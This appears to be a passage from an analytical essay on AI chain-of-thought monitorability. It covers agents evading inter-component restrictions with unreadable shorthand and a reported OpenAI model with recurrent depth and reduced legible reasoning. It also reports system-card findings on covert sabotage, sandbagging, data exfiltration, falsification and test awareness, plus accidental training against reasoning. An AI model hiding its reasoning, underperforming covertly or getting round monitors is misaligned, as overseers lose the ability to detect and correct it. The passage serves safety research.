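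An assembled system depends on its designer controlling which components can send text to which others. OpenAI had set such restrictions here, but the agents found a way around them. A safety argument that checks every intended connection can therefore miss an unintended one. This problem applies to claim 3 and to any depth limit that assumes the builder knows every place where components can store or exchange information.

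The messages were text, but people found them hard to read. Agents often ran abbreviated words together into long strings, with little context. Other agents seemed to understand the messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Components built on one model might develop the same kind of shorthand. The system would then rely on their messages, as claim 1 requires, but a human reviewer would struggle to follow them.

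### The report about GPT-6 Astra

Two months later, a public dispute arose over readable reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's forthcoming model would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source, who said the technique was recurrent depth. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

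*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports other reactions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had needed the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack. Several critics were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning out of sight.

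Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model, and promised more details of the architecture later. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the use of recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed The Information's story.

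Astra therefore probably uses some recurrence, but these statements don't establish which layers it repeats, how many times it repeats them, or whether someone could raise that number by changing a setting. Outsiders can't check the comparison with GPT-4 either, because OpenAI has not published that model's architecture. The figure also means little without the method used to calculate it, since the two published methods can give depths that differ by more than a factor of two for the same model.

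### Better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra in September with a system card, a document describing its safety tests. The card reports a substantial fall in how much the model's chain of thought reveals about its misbehaviour. The release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "our most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what its developers and users intend. Results in the two documents support both claims.

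| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target, in a test based on the July incident | 48% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Monitor reading only the reasoning caught deliberate underperformance, when the model was told to hide it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |

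Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. When Astra's chains of thought were longer, monitors mostly did as well as they had with Sol. The exceptions included a test on health questions, in which a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion. The same thing happened in a test of destructive actions.

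A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but part of that gain is misleading. In one test where both models secretly sent out confidential figures, Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as image captions. Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done, though OpenAI says it intended to hide it no less than Sol did.

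When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems secretly, a specialised monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions almost always detected the sabotage. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to, and the first stage of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system caught almost none of it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This difficulty weakens claim 4 as well as claim 2, because builders who set limits by testing need the system to perform as well as it can.

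The evidence of good behaviour depends on how well monitors detect misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if each model had misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor had caught 80 cases from Sol and 40 from Astra, flags would have fallen by half with no improvement in behaviour. The drop is evidence of better behaviour only if detection stayed about as good, and the system card reports that monitors with access to everything generally did worse with Astra.

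Results that don't depend on a monitor are stronger. In one such test, a data-falsification test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo also found that Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI had also increased training against the behaviour seen in July, so a perfect score on a test based on that incident may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

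### The company's case and what caused the decline

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that a model's own alignment is the main protection in public use, with monitoring as an additional layer. It extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. It also said it would not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that models are aligned, but did not say what the limit was.

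OpenAI largely agreed with its critics about the trend. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He attributes this to models' growing ability to control their written reasoning and to do without it, both of which OpenAI's November study later measured. He adds that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages.

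Pachocki hopes to combine reading chains of thought with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. He also argues that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes two of his colleagues. Tomek Korbak said that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", and Micah Carroll wanted companies to agree on shared limits so that none would gain by giving up this monitoring.

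The cause was more disputed. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. That statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to work without writing. The November study found that some architectural changes do increase that ability, so recurrent depth could have contributed to it in Astra. OpenAI has said it did not intend Astra to write less.

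Astra and Sol differ in ability, training and probably architecture, so comparing them can't show whether legible reasoning makes a model safer. The comparison does show that, at least in tests, one model can be easier to monitor than another and still behave worse. OpenAI had protected its models' reasoning since 2024 to keep it legible, but legibility still declined greatly in one generation. A bounded design could lose legibility in the same way if it relied on a similar policy and nothing in its structure enforced that policy.

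### Training on chains of thought by mistake

Developers have also accidentally broken their own rules against grading reasoning. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.4 mini and other models, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several cases at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the system that calculates rewards. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in far fewer training episodes, and the post argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding that one. It also describes an earlier miscommunication about the exposure of Opus 4's reasoning.

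Showing a model's reasoning to the scorer doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. A scorer that only compares the final answer with a key ignores the reasoning. But if the scorer is a language model that marks down suspicious text, the model being trained could score higher by making its reasoning look innocent. At an exposure rate of 8%, it would have 80,000 chances to do so in a million attempts. Nobody has a copy of Mythos trained without the error, so outsiders can't measure the effect.

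*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* concludes that the largest error significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. It also includes thanks to Anthropic for disclosing so much, since outsiders could not otherwise have known about the errors. OpenAI says only that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning.

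That wording seems appropriate, given that an error at Anthropic went unnoticed across three models. Outsiders would need the training logs to check it. Few companies could afford to train a large base model, so most builders of confined systems would have to start from someone else's and would inherit any such mistakes, however careful they were in their own training.
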